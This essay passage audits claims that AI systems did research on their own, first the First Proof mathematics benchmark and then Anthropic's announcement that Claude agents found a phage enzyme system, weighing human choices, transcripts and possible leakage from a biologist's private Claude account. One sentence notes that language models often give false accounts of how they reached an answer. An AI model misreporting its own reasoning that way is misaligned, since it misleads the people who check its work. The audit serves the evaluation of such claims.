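| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that current systems can prove research lemmas with no human help during the run. It is weaker evidence that ProofCouncil's harness helps. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra as its main model, solved two more of the ten problems than GPT-6 Astra did, but that difference could easily be luck. The two arms also differ in more than the harness, because ProofCouncil calls models from Anthropic and Google as well. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. In the second batch, an earlier version of ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems that *ProofCouncil* (2026) analyses, and a single query to its main model solved four. That difference is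 in the same direction but is also small.

First Proof tests a narrower claim than many headlines make. People chose every question, and each came with the assurance that a proof of at most 12 pages existed. Some questions also stated the conclusion. Schwartz's problem asked for a proof that a certain number is √3, while another in the same batch asked the systems to prove or disprove a statement. The problems weren't a random sample. For the second batch, the organisers kept only problems that several leading models had failed to solve in preliminary tests, so the scores don't measure how often AI would succeed on the lemmas mathematicians meet in their everyday work.

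An evaluator could easily adapt the design. Contributors could submit a hundred problems in open form, and a lottery could pick thirty. Some could be questions the contributors had failed to answer, so that selection would no longer imply that a problem had a short proof. The main obstacle is the specialists' time, since even the second batch's ten problems needed thirty referees.

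## A worked audit: Claude and the array-associated reverse transcriptases

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running on Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. People had chosen the subject of the search and reviewed its results. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen objected that he had kept the same finding in his Claude account. An auditor therefore has to check nearly every point where human choices can enter.

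A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells normally do. Bacteria often use such enzymes to defend themselves against phages, the viruses that infect them. CRISPR, better known as a gene-editing tool, is another bacterial defence. It includes an array, a stretch of DNA in which short repeats alternate with guide sequences. RNA copies of the guides lead a protein to matching DNA, which it cuts. Anthropic named its find array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and an array of evenly spaced repeating units, each about 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and nobody knows what it does.

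### Which claim to test

The announcement came in several versions. Anthropic's post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The accompanying preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, concludes that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies" and start biological discoveries. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might become a new way to edit genes. According to the summary of Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own".

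Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, wrote more cautiously that Anthropic's lab "had used AI agents to discover an unusual pattern of DNA". That is closer to the evidence, because earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and the new parts are the array and the partner gene. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In already public data from a *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, points out that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. The three parts occur together across a family of phages, which is a good reason to think they form one system, but nobody has demonstrated that they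 do, and there is no evidence of gene editing.

An auditor could test the claim that Claude agents, given one research brief and a database, noticed a repeat array and a partner gene beside a known reverse transcriptase, and that nobody had suggested or previously described either one.

### Who decided what

The published accounts are detailed enough to fill in most of a contribution record. Asterisks mark entries that are inferences.

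| When | Decision | Who made it | What it revealed about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Study reverse transcriptases | The authors | Which class of enzymes to look at |
| Before the search | Use a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters | The authors | Nothing about arrays |
| Before the search | Build a harness in which one agent does each task and a second reviews it | Anthropic's staff* | Nothing about arrays, unless its instructions mention them |
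| Before the search | Write the brief | The authors* | The goal, and whatever else the full text contains |
| During the search | Score 3,564 candidate partner families | Agents, by criteria that they or the brief set* | Depends on who set the criteria |
| During the search | Read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme | An agent | Nothing from people |
| During the search | Report the array as a possible new system | The same agent | Nothing from people |
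| After the search | Pursue ART out of 19 reports | The authors* | Which report deserved more work |
| After the search | Test whether phages use the array | Human scientists | Nothing, since the pattern was already fixed |
| 23 September | Call the pattern a "novel enzyme system" | Anthropic | Nothing, but it widened the claim |

The first row contains the largest human contribution that is certain. Yoon and colleagues write that they "chose" reverse transcriptases as a test case, because the enzymes are widespread and biotechnology already depends on them. About 200,000 of the 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar sequences) in the database turned out to be reverse transcriptases. Choosing that class removed all but one cluster in 9,500, which contributed about 13 bits.

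That baseline is too strict, because no biologist would pick clusters at random. If a specialist looking for new tools would have considered about twenty classes of enzyme, choosing one supplied only 4.3 bits. The paper discloses the choice, so it isn't smuggling, but it does mean that Claude did not decide that reverse transcriptases were worth studying. An auditor could measure how much the choice helped by giving the agents the same database and asking them to find new molecular systems of any kind.

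The brief is harder to judge from a summary. According to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a single prompt asked Claude to look for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases. But one prompt can contain a lot of guidance, such as the 30,000 tokens of advice in Anthropic's protein-design study. An auditor should read the whole prompt and the harness's standing instructions, looking for any mention of repeats, arrays, non-coding DNA or neighbouring genes. An instruction to inspect the DNA on both sides of each enzyme would be ordinary advice for this kind of work, but an instruction to look for repeats there would supply a key idea.

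### From 1.9 billion clusters to one system

The search lasted 21.5 hours and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens (about 227,000 per session), according to the preprint's figures, as given by Constantin. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and could open new tasks as they went.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Reverse transcriptase clusters that the agents recovered | About 200,000 |
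| Candidate partner families that they scored | 3,564 |
| Reports that they filed for people to read | 19 |
| Systems that Anthropic announced | 1 |

The post's figures are slightly different: about 950 agents, 21 hours, 210 million tokens, 3,500 candidate systems and 20 reports. Most of this is harmless rounding. But 949 sessions over 21.5 hours doesn't necessarily mean that 950 copies of Claude were working at once. And a candidate system is not the same as a partner family, which is a group of similar proteins whose genes sit near the enzymes' genes.

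The second difference matters because ART came from a side path, although the numbers make it look as if it survived each round of a systematic ranking. An agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. This helps Claude's case because a human scoring rule is less likely to have led the agents to the array. It also makes the result look less repeatable, because another search might never take that path.

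One success in one search is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. Agents can also give very different answers to the same request, even on simpler tasks. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking Claude Sonnet 4 three times for a set of Ebola virus sequences that should have contained 266 records, and getting 106, then 15, then 5. Sonnet 4 is a much older model, and newer ones did far better on the same benchmark, so this doesn't show how Mythos 5 would perform, but it is a good reason to repeat the search. If eight out of ten new searches found ART, the true rate would probably be somewhere between 44 and 97 per cent.

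An auditor also needs to know how many attempts there were, including any earlier searches of other enzyme classes. Specialists could sort the other 18 reports into new systems, known systems and mistakes, which would give a success rate for the agents' judgement.

### What people did after the search

Recul reports that, according to Anthropic, the company's involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. That account omits the decision that ART deserved experiments and a paper, which someone made after the agents filed their 19 reports for human review. Picking one of the 19 supplied up to 4.2 bits of information if whoever chose had only the reports to go on, but none if the agents had already ranked ART first.

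The preprint's abstract places ART "among the top candidates", which suggests that it stood out, but an auditor would want the agents' own ranking from before anyone read the reports. If none exists, the auditor could, as a substitute, ask the September version of Mythos 5, without web access, to rank the 19, and ask several reverse transcriptase specialists who have not heard of ART to do the same. If the model and the specialists both put ART near the top, the authors' selection added little.

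The project therefore had two phases, and only the first was autonomous. Nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours of searching. Afterwards the authors took over, and any analysis Claude did for them was directed work, even if Claude wrote all the code. An auditor should mark each finding in the preprint with the phase it came from. Claude observed the array in the first phase. Other findings could come from either phase, such as that arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of the repeat, or that none has CRISPR's usual genes nearby. An auditor can determine the phase of these findings only from the logs.

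The post's phrase "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process" describes how Anthropic hopes to do biology in general, so it would be unfair to quote it against the claim of autonomy. It is more relevant that the same team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If the team had trained Mythos 5 to examine the DNA around reverse transcriptases, the model would have started with a skill that people had chosen with this kind of problem in mind. Training in biology is no more suspicious than a student's education, but training on examples very like ART would be, so the auditor should ask for a list of the biology tasks that the team contributed.

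Anthropic's website lists changes to the post on 7 and 28 October, after the dispute began. The opening, including the phrase about high-level direction, is the same in both versions. The company could remove any doubt about the rest by publishing the original text with the edits marked.

### What the transcripts and internal signals establish

Yoon and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that Claude itself noticed the array: transcripts of the agents' sessions and measurements of activity inside the model.

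In the transcripts, an agent examining the DNA beside the enzyme gene called it "spectacular" and wrote that it could see a tandem repeat array (a row of copies, one after another) "by eye". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report. Because the agent described the pattern before it searched the literature, it probably did not get the idea from a paper it found during that search. If nobody sent a message in those 21.5 hours, nobody hinted at the array during the run either. The transcript is much better evidence than a summary the model writes afterwards. To confirm that the idea was the agent's own, an auditor would read the complete session, including the instructions at the top and everything the agent had opened earlier.

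A language model turns text into large sets of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that appear whenever the text has a particular property. Yoon and colleagues attribute the agent's observation to internal signals of this kind in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the agent's statement that it saw the repeats in the sequence. Such statements are worth checking because language models often give false accounts of how they reached an answer.

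But the signals are almost no help in determining whether Mythos 5 already knew about ART. If it had learned about ART in training, the same signals would still have responded when it read the repeats in the DNA. The signals also can't explain why the agent thought these repeats were worth reporting, when genomes are full of repeats that mean very little.

An auditor could use three simple inputs to distinguish recognition from memory. The auditor would have to run them on the September version of Mythos 5 without web access, because ART is now public.

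| What the model receives | If it recognised the pattern in the DNA | If it already knew about ART |
|---|---|---|
| The original DNA | It reports an array | It reports an array |
| The same DNA with the array's letters shuffled | It reports nothing unusual | It may still expect an array |
| Only the enzyme's protein sequence, with a request to predict what lies beside the gene | It predicts an array no more often than for other enzymes | It predicts an array more often than for other enzymes |

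The last row is the most useful. If the model predicted units of about 200 nucleotides for this enzyme but not for a hundred similar ones, that would be strong evidence that it had prior knowledge. A negative result would be weaker evidence that it had none, because a model can have learned something that it doesn't produce on request.

An ordinary computer program would make a good comparison, because software for finding tandem repeats has existed for decades and a short script could run it on the DNA around all 200,000 clusters. A person who thought to look for repeats could therefore have found ART's array without an AI system. Yoon and colleagues argue that conventional searches miss anomalies because people specify in advance which features to look for, which is true of searches that did not look for repeats. The number of places the script flagged would indicate what Claude added.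 If there were only 30, a biologist could have read them all in an afternoon, and the main achievement was thinking to look. Picking ART out of 30,000 would have taken real judgement.

### What biologists had already published

The idea that an array might matter was already available to Claude. Anthropic recounts in its own post that CRISPR first came to attention as an unusual repeat sequence in bacterial DNA, and textbooks on the subject include that story. A closer precedent is TIGR-Tas, a family of systems in phages and parasitic bacteria that Faure, Saito and colleagues described in *Science*. Those systems also pair a repeat array with a protein, and short RNAs from the array guide the protein to DNA. People found these systems through a search they designed themselves, starting from part of Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in CRISPR.

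Biologists had also linked reverse transcriptases to partner proteins and to RNA that doesn't code for protein. In a retron, a well-studied bacterial system, the enzyme copies part of a dedicated RNA into DNA. Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who disputes Anthropic's claim, had led published work in this area. *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource* credits him and his colleagues with sorting retrons into 13 types, using 1,928 reference sequences.

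Some of these enzymes produce repeats. *Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems* describes one, DRT2, that copies the same RNA over and over into a long chain of DNA. Another, DRT10, makes tandem-repeat DNA from an RNA template, according to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*. Both differ from ART, whose repeats are already in the phage's genome. But a biologist who knew this work would have had good reason to look more closely at a long row of repeats beside a reverse transcriptase.

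So Claude worked from public information and recognised a known clue in a new place. It should get the credit a doctoral student would get for doing the same, but not the credit due to whoever first realised that repeat arrays were worth looking for.

### The dispute with Mario Rodríguez Mestre

Mestre used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. According to Recul, which draws on CNN's reporting, he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He told CNN that his unpublished work describes the same viral signatures and called it "essentially the same finding". Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds that his team had studied the enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' headline, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on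 its own?* (2026), presents this as a doubt about autonomy, but Mestre's account raises three separate questions.

Dated drafts could quickly settle who noticed the array first. If Mestre's drafts from before the search describe the array and the partner gene, he noticed them first, and Anthropic's statement that Claude appears to be the first to notice them is wrong. It would still have been an honest mistake, since the agent's literature search could not have found a private draft. Claude could still have found the array independently, as often happens when scientists study the same thing at the same time.

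Mythos 5 may have learned about the array from Mestre's conversations, but the match between Mestre's and Claude's findings is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The array is in the phage's DNA, so anyone who reads the right stretch will see it, even without a leak. The Navier–Stokes dispute is different because it involves similar proofs from two groups, and mathematicians can ask whether both would have chosen that route independently.

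Better evidence would come from choices that the DNA doesn't determine. Mestre and Anthropic each had to decide where a repeat begins, which phages belong to the family and how to divide it into groups. If Claude's report contained the same unusual choices as Mestre's drafts, or one of his mistakes, coincidence would be a poor explanation. A neutral specialist could compare the drafts with the agent's original report and the transcript without publishing any of them.

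Anthropic's records would be more direct evidence. As with Buckmaster's and Alpöge's accounts, a neutral examiner could use them to trace whether Mestre's files entered a dataset for the model. A general denial that Anthropic trains on users' transcripts would have to cover those files and any text that other models had generated from them. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

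Another company's model could provide an independent check if it had a training cutoff before 23 September, no web access, and enough ability to do this kind of work. If that model also reported the array when given the same brief and database, Mestre's Claude account was evidently not necessary for the discovery. If it failed, it might only be worse at reading DNA.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that much more scientific knowledge and human direction went into the search than "autonomous discovery" implies. That question remains, and other biologists' remarks have some bearing on it. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, who called such systems "really good at grunt work" when specialists direct them and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors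 are senior molecular biologists.

Their expertise makes the brief more important, though it isn't evidence that they steered the agents. Specialists hear about unpublished work at conferences and from colleagues, and a rumour about odd reverse transcriptases in phages could have influenced the choice of test case without anyone remembering it. The auditor should ask each author separately what they had heard about such systems before the search, and when. Mestre could list the people he had presented his work to.

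The other remarks are mostly about how much the result matters. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and one of the scientists who described TIGR-Tas, called the result "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results are preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing. Neither remark helps to establish who did the work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London did address that question. He thought an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data, which agrees with the transcripts.

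### A verdict for each stage

| Part of the claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chose what to study | Unsupported. The authors chose reverse transcriptases and the database | Records in which Claude proposed them first |
| Nobody guided the agents during the search | Supported by the preprint's account | A human message, or a restart that passed on what an earlier run had learned |
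| An agent noticed the array | Supported by the transcripts and, more weakly, by the internal signals | A brief or harness that told agents to look for repeats |
| The agents chose ART for further work | Unsupported. They filed 19 reports, and people reviewed them | A ranking by the agents, from before the review, with ART at the top |
| Nobody had noticed the array before | Undecidable from public evidence | Mestre's dated drafts |
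| Claude's finding owed nothing to Mestre's work | Undecidable from public evidence | Training records for his account; a comparison of arbitrary choices; the test with only the enzyme's sequence |
| Agents can do this reliably | Undecidable from one search | Ten repeats, and a count of earlier searches |
| The three parts work together as a system | Plausible, but not yet shown | An experiment in which the enzyme acts on the array's RNAs |
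| ART can edit genes | Unsupported | A demonstration of editing |

"Claude-led" therefore describes the search fairly but the project poorly. Anthropic could accurately announce that its scientists chose a class of enzymes, Claude agents searched it for a day without help and noticed an unusual array, and the scientists then selected that array for testing. The announcement should leave out "first" until somebody has compared the drafts.

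Anthropic could do most of the missing work itself. Ten more 21.5-hour searches, run one after another, would take about nine days, and Anthropic could shorten the brief to two sentences for half of them. The tests with shuffled DNA and with the enzyme's sequence alone would take much less time. Someone outside the company should choose the control sequences and score the answers, because everyone at Anthropic who might do so now knows where the array is.
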